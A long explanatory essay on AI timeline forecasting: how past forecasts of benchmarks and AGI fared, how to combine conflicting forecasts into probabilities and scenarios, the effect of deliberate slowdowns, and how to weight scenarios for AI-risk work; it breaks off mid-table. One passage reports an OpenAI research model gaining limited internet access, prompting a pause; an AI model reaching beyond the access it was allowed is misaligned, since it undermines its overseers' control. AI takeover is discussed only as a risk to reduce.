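A forecast can be used to judge a forecaster only if it includes an event, a deadline and a probability. One common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives a 2% chance to an event that happens scores (1 − 0.02)² = 0.96, close to the worst possible score of 1. Answering 50% to everything always scores 0.25, so a forecaster who averages more than that would have done better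 to answer 50% every time.

The State of AI Report, an annual review by an investor, grades its own predictions in public, which is rare. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. Whether that is a good record depends on how daring the predictions were. A better test is whether a forecaster beats a simple rule, such as assuming that nothing will change or that the current trend will continue.

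Forecasters' ranges can also be too narrow. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini describes asking readers for 90% ranges on questions such as how the best AI would rank in a programming contest. On that question, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half of them can contain the answer, whatever it turns out to be, when nine in ten should. People may well be similarly overconfident in the 80% intervals they give for strong AGI.

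### Forecasts that were too slow

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about threats to humanity. By the time of the review, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Language models had done much better than expected on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and understanding long texts (QuALITY). The experts had given probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores the models reached, and the superforecasters had given 9%, 7% and 20%. AI also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

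The four misses, all in the same direction, are closer to one miss than to four separate ones, because advances in the same kind of model produced all four results. If the results had been independent, the experts' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 500 that all four would happen. If the results tended to occur together, the chance could have been as high as 8.6%, the lowest probability the experts gave any of the four. The superforecasters missed badly in either case, since their figures imply a chance of at most 2.3%.

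Neither group underestimated technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both failed to beat the two simple rules. The group median was much more accurate than a typical individual, but it didn't beat the trend line either. The rules had an advantage, since many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Still, anyone whose date for an AI milestone is far from the trend line should have a good reason.

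In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared dated forecasts with 18 months of results. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) also checks whether the results fell within his own stated ranges. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests expecting something in six to 18 months when company leaders say it will happen in six.

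| What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
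| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher, December 2024: about 2054 | Probably September 2026, though mathematicians have yet to validate the proof |

In August 2025, Todd began making his own formal forecasts for the institute's expert panel. He expected faster progress than most, but two of his five forecasts were still much too slow, and he had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a mathematics problem by the end of 2027. Results for the other three are within his ranges so far, though his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

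The timing of the comparison somewhat exaggerates how much forecasters underestimated AI progress. Several of the forecasts are for the end of 2026, so by October AI could already have exceeded them but couldn't yet have fallen short. This can't explain misses as large as the one on FrontierMath, where AI got within three points of Todd's 2030 figure more than three years early.

He blames two mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and because he couldn't tell whether that would last, he often forecast something halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also misread low scores. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that has just doubled its score to 10% is more likely to reach 20% next than 12%.

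A large forecasting error can also come from a small test. In late 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to solve 14% of the hardest problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, apparently five years ahead of the forecast. A reader pointed out that there were only 15 problems, that GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them.

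Researchers haven't always underestimated the pace of AI progress. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which presented the first AI Impacts survey, noted that its nearer milestones would eventually show how reliable individual experts were. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the survey's 32 milestones in 2023 and judged the forecasts "just right" overall. But a review for Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had underestimated progress on benchmarks.

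### A group that got the benchmarks about right

More than 400 people, most of them early in AI careers, answered a survey by the website AI Digest around the start of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of the year with what happened.

| Question | Level when they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
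| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software bugs | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
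| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

(Where the table gives two starting levels, OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open.)

These forecasters were within a point on FrontierMath, although Todd, forecasting months later, expected a lower score a full year after that. They did much worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. Their revenue forecasts were too low, partly because the survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure. The companies were earning about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19 billion, which was still too low. They also gave just a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did.

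Forecasts of public attention, by contrast, were too high. Some respondents expected job losses and safety fears to make AI a leading political worry within the year. This is a reason for planners to be cautious about relying on public pressure to bring regulation before AI becomes powerful.

### *AI 2027* at about three-quarters speed

Because *AI 2027* is a story, its creators can't grade it with a Brier score, so they estimate how fast real events are moving compared with the scenario. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the real pace at about 65% of the scenario's.

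The scenario came out in April 2025, and its takeoff, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, begins 21 months later, in January 2027. At 65% of that pace, the wait becomes 21 ÷ 0.65 = 32 months, so takeoff would start at the end of 2027 and finish in mid-2029. The project expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years, so it moved takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

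By the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast, which implies an automated coder in mid-2027. AI may have sped up between the two gradings, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because the project had dropped some old predictions from the calculation. One of these was that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, when it had reached only 74.5%. The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. In the first grading, averaging over categories gave about 65%, but averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, because almost half of them were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule.

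The scenario's creators are grading their own work, though they publish the spreadsheet and admit to misses. They had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but in early 2026 they put the lead at two months at most. In the scenario, China merges its AI companies into a single national effort, which had not happened by mid-2026. The biggest error was again in the forecast of public attention. Even this scenario's revenue forecast was too low. Todd notes that it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

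Lifland's model for the scenario predicted a superhuman coder at the end of 2028, but he set his own median at 2030 to allow for mistakes he couldn't identify. In the summer of 2026, he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth.

### Forecasts of AGI that ran too early

*2025 in AI predictions* includes Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human in 2025, which was wrong by any demanding definition. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted AGI by 2027 in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two as open and two as too early to grade.

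Anthropic made the most important early forecast in March 2025, when it told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant AI that could match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and carry out weeks of work by itself, which is close to strong AGI. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt proposed calling the forecast false if, by the start of July 2027, AI clearly couldn't automate AI research, other remote scientific research, or most remote office jobs. He gave powerful AI by early 2027 a 6% chance.

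The deadline is still ahead, but Greenblatt also worked out the milestones that would probably have to come first. By June 2026, AI would complete most engineering tasks that take an AI company's staff two weeks. By September, it would complete most tasks that take many months, and research engineers would work five times as fast. By December, it would do virtually all research engineering.

AI is well behind the forecast on the length of tasks it can do. Greenblatt suggested halving METR's horizons to estimate how AI does on a company's own engineering work. Halving GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a work week gives about 20 hours, a quarter of the June milestone. OpenAI's figures for its own researchers' tasks are lower still. AI seems to be ahead of the forecast on speed, since Anthropic's staff said in METR's October assessment that AI made them about 12 times as productive. However, people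 are poor judges of their own productivity.

Greenblatt based his doubts partly on a trend that also proved too slow. The trend implied a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview had reached both by April. So 6% may have been too low, although Anthropic's date will probably still pass without powerful AI.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by sometime between June and September 2025. Greenblatt judged that it wasn't, and even Anthropic reported a figure of 80% for its own code in 2026. If Todd's rule for company leaders also holds over longer periods, powerful AI would arrive between early 2027 and late 2030.

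Every failed forecast of strong AGI so far has been too early, because until AGI arrives, a forecast can fail only when its date passes. Nobody can show that a forecast of 2045 is wrong until AGI arrives or 2045 passes without it. The failures therefore count more against the people who made those forecasts than against short timelines in general.

### Whether short-range accuracy carries over

The AI Digest survey gives planners little reason to trust a forecaster's date for strong AGI just because that forecaster has an excellent record on benchmarks. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* remarks that, since the respondents were about right on benchmarks, one might naively conclude that HLMI is on track for 2030. But those who expected it later did about equally well, so the same reasoning would also support a later date.

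Forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about how much those scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Erdil, whose timelines differ largely because Erdil thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close high-level machine intelligence is. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* points out that benchmarks favour clearly defined tasks. Someone who predicts the scores well has shown skill at forecasting performance on such tasks, but may know no more than anyone else about when AI will be able to manage a café.

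A forecaster's bad record doesn't refute their arguments, either. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy", and Marcus was badly wrong. But his objection in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's graph sets a low bar, success at half of the tasks, doesn't depend on his forecasting record.

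These records are even less informative about economic transformation. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania separates the forecast that AI will improve very fast from the forecast that it will transform the world. He thinks the first has clearly been right, so he is all the more puzzled that he can't see the growth or the job losses. Revenue is better evidence than a test score because customers pay for what they expect to use, and it has beaten even optimistic forecasts. But revenue of $100 billion a year is only about 0.3% of American GDP. Most forecasters, including people with short timelines such as Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, so the lack of one doesn't help us choose between fast and slow views of the 2030s.

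The Forecasting Research Institute hoped its 2022 tournament would show whether accurate short-range forecasters hold different views about the distant future from less accurate ones. On the 38 questions resolved so far, the correlations between accuracy and beliefs about the risks to humanity by 2100 were all close to zero. With so few questions, the analysis could easily have missed a weak link. It also covered beliefs about risks, not about when transformative AI will arrive.

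The organisers also had people predict one another's forecasts, as a substitute for waiting until 2100 to see who was right. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the superforecasters who were best at this put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst put it at 7%. Among experts the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Predicting other people's forecasts well may be a sign of good judgement, but a forecaster who does so can still share their mistakes, and most people in this tournament made the same mistake about AI benchmarks.

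Little other research is available. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) listed as an open question whether people whose probabilities are reliable over a few years stay reliable over much longer periods. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* notes, as a reason for hope, that long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware, solar energy and genomics has been remarkably regular, even though nobody can predict the individual breakthroughs. That regularity helps most when the milestone is a point on a curve someone is already measuring, such as a price or a test score, but strong AGI isn't on any such curve.

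The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will affirm by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

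## How to turn conflicting forecasts into probabilities

Past accuracy doesn't show whose date for strong AGI to believe, so a planner has to combine forecasts that conflict. Choosing the most persuasive forecaster would waste what the others know. Averaging everybody's dates would be no better, because the dates refer to different events and rest on different assumptions. It is safer to work in this order:

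1. Fix the event, and decide whether it happens in a laboratory, in ordinary firms or in the economic statistics.
2. Set aside forecasts of other events, even those that use the same word.
3. Restore any condition missing from the headline figure, such as "if it happens this century".
4. Mix the remaining distributions, giving each a stated weight.
5. Split the result into scenarios that call for different actions.

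### Deciding which forecasts to keep

Suppose a planner wants to know when the first working strong AGI will exist. Two forecasts from earlier sections come close to this event: Kokotajlo's distribution for AI that matches top experts, and the AGI forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Both set a slightly higher bar than strong AGI. Forecasts of the automated coder or of economic growth are about different events, so they shouldn't be combined with these two.

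Forecasts of harder or easier events can still limit the probability of strong AGI. Machines that could do every task, including surgery and plumbing (HLMI), could also do every cognitive task, so they would count as strong AGI. If HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, strong AGI must have at least a 50% chance by then. Strong AGI also can't be more likely by a given date than an easier milestone it would automatically meet, so the probability of that milestone is an upper limit.

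Forecasters disagree even when they use the same definition. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. This happened again in November 2026, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and his colleagues thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely in 2027, but thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the probability somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting.

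### Restoring the missing condition

The expert panel's median figures were an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, a median date of 2050. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40, or 40%.

Applying the same multiplication to the panel's other conditional dates gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 60% chance by 2065. The cumulative probability passes 50% only in the late 2050s, so quoting 2050 as the experts' median makes AGI sound about seven years closer than the panel's answers imply.

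The 40% is only approximate, because the 80% and the 2050 are separate medians and may come from different people. A hypothetical panel of three experts shows how this matters. The first gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it arrives this century, a 20% chance of arriving by 2050. The second says 50% and 50%, and the third says 95% and 90%. The median answers are 80% and 50%, as in the real panel. But the experts' chances of AGI by 2050 are 16%, 25% and about 86%, so their median is 25%, not 40%. A planner with access to the individual answers should multiply each expert's two answers first, then take the median.

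Other conditions need one more term:

P(by a date) = P(condition holds) × P(by that date if it holds) + P(condition fails) × P(by that date if it fails).

For the panel, the last part is zero, because AGI that doesn't arrive before 2100 can't have arrived by 2050. It is above zero when the condition is something like continued investment, which Sarma and colleagues largely assume. They list several things that could end the current boom, including tighter credit, a technical plateau and a public backlash. AGI could still arrive after any of these, but probably later.

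### Mixing the distributions

Forethought divides Kokotajlo's March 2026 curve by American presidential term, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next and 13% in the one after. That gives a cumulative probability of 63% by January 2033 and 76% by January 2037. His median was 2030, so the probability by the end of that year is about 50%. By the end of 2040 it is about 80%.

These figures also show how his forecast would change if AI didn't reach his threshold. If it hasn't done so by January 2029, the chance that it does in the next term is 35 ÷ 72, or 49%. If it still hasn't by January 2033, the chance for the following term falls to 13 ÷ 37, or 35%. Hastings-Woodhouse gives a reason to expect such a decline in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*. Companies probably can't keep scaling up this fast beyond about 2030, because a trillion-dollar computing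 cluster would be close to the limit of what the American economy could sustain.

To mix two forecasts, multiply each probability by its forecaster's weight and add the results. The weights must sum to 1.

| Chance of strong AGI | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | 50% | 80% |
| Expert panel, with the condition restored | 5% | 22% |
| Two-thirds Kokotajlo, one-third panel | 35% | 61% |
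| Equal weights | 28% | 51% |
| One-third Kokotajlo, two-thirds panel | 20% | 41% |

The panel's 5% is a guess, because the earliest figure it published is for 2039. The mixtures keep both the early peak and the long tail. Averaging the two medians, 2030 and about 2057, would give a date in the early 2040s, but a plan built around that date would suit neither forecast.

The weights are a judgement, and they matter a great deal. It helps to base them on evidence instead of on how many experts agree. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo, Cotra and Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, all voicing alarm within a few weeks. They belong to a small circle (Cotra works at METR and is married to Christiano), and the most influential new evidence was METR's heavily redacted report. Because all three have read that report,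 they are not independent sources, but the report is still a reason to move some weight towards early dates.

Kokotajlo's March figures are now out of date. In November he and his colleagues gave the same milestone a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, as Lifland and colleagues reported. If that implies an 80% chance by the end of 2030, and the forecast has a weight of one-third, the mixture would rise from 20% to 30%.

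### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord thinks almost everyone should have a wide distribution, for two reasons. First, many intelligent and well-informed people disagree about AI, and they draw on different fields whose insights no single person can judge. Settling on a narrow range of years would mean believing that your peers almost never see things more clearly than you do, when presumably they do about half the time. Second, most of the forecasters are very uncertain. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each published a distribution for AI that could replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the curves overlapped a lot, and Ord thinks simply mixing the three would be a reasonable approach.

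His own forecast, from March 2026, uses the takeover threshold from the first section. The median is 2038, and the 80% interval runs from three to 100 years away. He also puts the chance within five years at about one in five. That gives roughly 10% by 2029, 20% by 2031, 50% by 2038 and 90% by 2126. He gave the same median in Wiblin's interview in July and said he couldn't rule out arrival within nine months.

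You can't use the argument from disagreement to decide how much weight a dissenter deserves once new evidence favours one side, and both of Ord's forecasts came before METR's November report. But a planner can respond to new evidence by changing the weights, without ignoring the other forecasters.

A more practical worry is that people can pick whatever date suits them from a range that spans a century. A minister could hear Ord's forecast, choose 2045 because it is credible and falls after her retirement, and do nothing. But more than half of Ord's probability lies before 2045, and she would be treating that probability as zero. The mayor in Ord's volcano example would make the same mistake if she listened only to the experts who expect a late eruption. A broad distribution requires the minister to prepare for more dates than a narrow one would.

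Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events are almost upon us, when only the bluntest responses will still be possible. Waiting until the experts agree would therefore leave only those responses. People who favour early dates can make the opposite mistake of planning only for those dates. Thezvi rejects any plan that needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, but he also rejects any plan that would fail if that arrival doesn't happen.

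### Four scenarios

A curve is hard to plan with, so the last step is to divide it into a few cases. A boundary between cases is useful only if people would act differently on either side of it.

| Scenario | What happens | Illustrative probability | Faster set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TAI with limited generality and strong AGI both arrive by the end of 2030 | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | Only TAI with limited generality arrives by the end of 2030 | 30% | 30% |
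| 3 | TAI with limited generality arrives in 2031–2040 | 30% | 15% |
| 4 | Neither arrives before 2041 | 20% | 5% |

Scenario 1 leaves about four years to prepare for both. In scenario 2, people spend some years working alongside AI that is extremely powerful at some things and poor at others. Scenario 3 leaves time for projects that take five or ten years, although the world would have changed by the time they produced results. Ord points out that by 2035 the United States could have a president nobody now expects, and the leading AI companies and their core technology could all have changed. In scenario 4, ordinary long-term plans turn out about right.

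The four scenarios cover every case under two rules. First, TAI counts as having arrived once the change is more or less locked in, which is how Open Philanthropy used the term. Second, if strong AGI comes first, TAI counts as having arrived at the same time. Someone who thinks strong AGI could exist for decades without changing much would need a fifth scenario.

The 20% for scenario 1 matches the mixture that gives Kokotajlo one-third of the weight, and it is close to Ord's one in five for his own milestone. The figures for TAI have weaker support. They imply an 80% chance of TAI by the end of 2040, while the expert panel gave a 35% chance that AI would matter at least as much as agriculture in 2040. Part of the gap exists because the panel was judging effects that society would already have felt. The illustrative probabilities are still on the early side, and a planner who trusted only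 the panel would put about 65% on scenario 4.

Sarma and colleagues advise planners to prepare for scenarios that are plausible, serious and neglected, as defence ministries do for wars they consider unlikely, rather than debate precise probabilities. That is good advice for deciding what to study, but anyone dividing a fixed budget still needs rough probabilities. Having two sets helps because, if the same choice is best under both, the planner doesn't have to decide which set is right.

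### Why the two arrivals need a joint forecast

Filling in the table requires knowing how the two arrivals are related, as well as how likely each one is. The illustrative set gives TAI a 50% chance by the end of 2030 and strong AGI a 20% chance. Strong AGI would almost certainly bring TAI with it, so the chance of both is about 20%. Multiplying the two forecasts would treat them as independent, which would give only a 10% chance of both and leave a 10% chance of strong AGI without TAI.

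The planner should therefore ask how likely strong AGI would be by the end of 2030 if TAI with limited generality had arrived by then. The answer is 40% in the illustrative set (0.2 ÷ 0.5) and 62.5% in the faster set (0.5 ÷ 0.8). Someone who prefers the faster set thus expects TAI to come sooner and strong AGI to follow it more quickly. The second expectation depends on whether they think automated researchers could soon fix AI's remaining weaknesses. In *AI 2027*, as AI Futures Project summarises it, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence within a year.

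Subtracting the median date for TAI from the median date for strong AGI doesn't show how much time will separate them. If strong AGI is equally likely to follow TAI within one year or after 25 years, the average gap is about 13 years, which is off by about 12 years in either case.

You can also use a joint forecast to update your probabilities as news arrives. If TAI with limited generality arrives by the end of 2030, scenarios 3 and 4 are ruled out, and the probabilities of the other two rise from 20% and 30% to 40% and 60%. If neither TAI nor strong general intelligence has arrived by then, scenario 3 rises to 60% and scenario 4 to 40%.

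### Allowing for a deliberate slowdown

The November forecasts from Lifland and his colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. It is best to estimate the effect of a slowdown separately, because it depends more on politics than on technology, and because a planner may want to know how much difference a policy could make.

The actual pauses in 2026 were short. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model from November until at least January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports a delay of six weeks or more, partly offset by smaller-scale research that continues in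 the meantime. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026).

A longer slowdown would need laws or agreements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) hoped that slowing down might add "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposed putting speed limits into law but called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". President Trump rejected the September proposal, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto concluded that it probably wouldn't happen. But Lotz expects the balance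 of power in Washington to shift soon and says that calls for restrictions are growing.

Suppose, then, that the probabilities in the table assume no slowdown, and that there is a 30% chance of one that delays both arrivals by two years. Such a delay wouldn't eliminate scenario 1, because AI that would have arrived by the end of 2028 would still arrive by the end of 2030. On Kokotajlo's curve, 28 of the 50 percentage points up to the end of 2030 fall before January 2029, which is 56%. If scenario 1 has the same shape, about 11 of its 20 points would survive the delay. Its probability becomes

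0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 11% ≈ 17%.

In the faster set, the same calculation lowers scenario 1 from 50% to about 43%. If the dates for TAI also have this shape, scenario 2 in the illustrative set falls from 30% to about 26%, and scenario 3 gains most of what the other two lose. By comparison, delaying everything by six weeks would lower scenario 1 by only about half a percentage point.

These figures may understate the effect, because governments are more likely to act if AI is advancing fast and causing frightening incidents, which is also when scenario 1 is most likely. If the chance of a slowdown in those circumstances were 60%, scenario 1 would fall to about 15%. But a two-year ban on new training might delay AI by less than two years. In Wiblin's interview, Ord warns that chips could pile up during a moratorium, leaving many developers ready to race when it ended. The expert panel was also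 forecasting what would actually happen, so some members have probably allowed for regulation already, and adjusting their forecasts for it could count the slowdown twice.

A slowdown could delay transformative AI and strong general intelligence by different amounts. Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would delay AI's effects on the economy while its abilities kept growing inside the laboratories. A ban on training larger models could instead slow the growth of those abilities while leaving firms free to spread the AI they already had.

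### Common mistakes

Quoting a single year is the most common mistake. Academics may mean it as a median, but Ord says most people treat it as the date when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. They then dismiss the forecaster, and perhaps everyone else who was worried about AI. Ord expects this to happen in 2027, because so many news outlets reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction.

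Another mistake is to treat the mode as the median. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave a 27% chance of arrival by then. A reader who took 2028 as his median would put that chance at 50%, nearly double his figure.

Mixed definitions can also make a forecaster seem to change his mind. In March, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts was 2030. In April, he and colleagues gave his median for the automated coder as mid-2028. Someone who treated both as forecasts of "AGI" would think he had moved his forecast about two years earlier in a month.

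Finally, people often hear "could" as "will". Ord believes that transformative AI could arrive under the current American president but probably won't. That possibility is a reason to have an emergency plan ready by January 2029, but a poor reason to cancel everything due to finish after that.

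## How to weigh a scenario by what can be changed in it

A planner can't decide where to put effort from probability alone, because the same effort achieves more in some scenarios than in others. Suppose a retraining agency can afford one new course. If AI changes office work slowly, which the agency thinks is 60% likely, a general computing course would get 100 people into better jobs. If AI replaces office staff suddenly, which it thinks is 20% likely, a course in skilled trades would do the same for 500. The computing course helps 0.6 × 100 = 60 people on average, and the trades course helps 0.2 × 500 = 100. The agency should run the trades course, although it prepares people for a scenario that is a third as likely.

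The number of people helped is the leverage in this example. Leverage is how much a given amount of effort improves the outcome if a particular scenario turns out to be the real one. The general rule is

weight of a scenario = probability × leverage.

Dividing each weight by the total turns the weights into percentages. Leverage is even harder to estimate than probability, and it depends on who is acting. Most writing about leverage is for people who want to make advanced AI less dangerous, and those people disagree about whether early or late scenarios offer more of it.

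### The case for favouring early arrival

If strong AGI arrives within a few years, only people who already work on its risks will have time to do much about them. If it arrives in 2045, governments, universities and companies will have had two decades to join that work. One extra researcher therefore makes up a much larger share of the total effort in the early scenario.

Today's safety researchers also have unusual influence. Many work for or alongside the leading AI companies, as Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) points out. They would probably lose much of that influence if a government took over AI development or Chinese developers moved ahead. AI that arrives soon will also probably resemble today's, so researchers can test precautions on existing models.

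Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned the argument about numbers into a formula. He compared human-level AI arriving "soon", within 20 years, with AI arriving "later", 20 to 70 years away. Nobody knew how hard it would be to make such AI safe, so he assumed that each doubling of the total work would add about the same amount to the chance of success. An extra unit of work is then worth less the more work others will do. The value of extra work on the early problem, relative to the later one, is

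(p_soon ÷ p_later) × (n_soon ÷ n_later) × (r_later ÷ r_soon),

where p is the probability of facing the problem, n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and r is all the work the problem will ever receive. The median guesses of his colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. They thought AI was less than a quarter as likely to arrive soon as later, yet extra work on the early problem still came out about three times as valuable.

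The result depends heavily on the last ratio, for which the guesses ranged from 1.4 to 30. At 1.4, the result drops to about 0.5, which favours working on the later problem. Cotton-Barratt counted dates up to 2035 as "soon", but Forethought now treats 2035 as a medium timeline.

### The case for favouring later arrival

A later arrival gives people time to build up money, skills and allies, as Ord argued in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. He thought an hour spent building a movement early might well produce a hundred hours of work later. But specific research done too early could be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, because it might tackle the wrong risk or duplicate what others would do anyway with better tools. He recommended putting more weight on growth and on working out priorities for a decade, then doing more specialist research. That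 decade is over, so on his schedule it is time for the specialist research even if AI is still 15 years away.

Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which supports much of the work on AI risk, has grown 10–25% a year. If that continued, its resources would grow about 2- to 6-fold from 2027 to 2035, and about 6- to 55-fold from 2027 to 2045. The top of that range is hard to believe, and movements also die out. Growth also helps less if everyone else working on the problem grows at the same rate, because the community's share of the total then stays the same.

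In Cotton-Barratt's second model, extra work attracts further work, so adding 1% to the total today leaves it 1% higher at every later date. The benefit no longer depends on the deadline, only on how much work people have already done. His colleagues' median guess was that the later problem had received three times as much work as the early one, which makes an extra unit of work on the early problem three times as useful. Multiplying that by the probability ratio of 0.22 gives 0.66, so work on the later problem is about 1.5 times as valuable. He designed the two models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth lay between them.

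Money is also easier to use well over a longer period. Forethought doubts that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on AI risk before the end of 2027, because new projects need staff and new staff need training. A slower arrival might also leave a long period in which funders could pay AI systems to do research, running as many copies as they could afford. But these points don't justify hoarding money. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) tentatively concluded that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. The actual rate at the time was at most 3%.

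Understanding improves with time too. Researchers have analysed some dangers, such as the use of AI to stage a coup, in depth only in the past few years. Some projects make sense only if there is time for them to produce results. It takes years for a student recruited at school to become useful, or for a politician who starts in a state legislature to reach national office.

### Forethought's estimates for 2027, 2035 and 2045

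The Forethought note, which Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill published in January 2026, compares three dates for the full automation of AI research.

| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Very likely a current leading American company | Probably the United States, perhaps through a newer company or the government, but possibly China | The United States or China, about equally likely |
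| What the world is like | Much as in early 2026, with little use of AI by governments or by industries other than software | People have had a decade to get used to AI at least as good as today's | AI has been part of everyday economic life for some time |
| What happens next | Very rapid improvement, driven mostly by software | Probably slower improvement | Probably slower still, with time to put human-level AI to work on the risks |

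People who argue about leverage often consider only how much risk they could remove. Taylor and MacAskill add that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future it saves is a good one:

value of the work = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover.

They each estimated the value of the future by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability is conditional on there being no AI takeover and on good outcomes in the rows above it.

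| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
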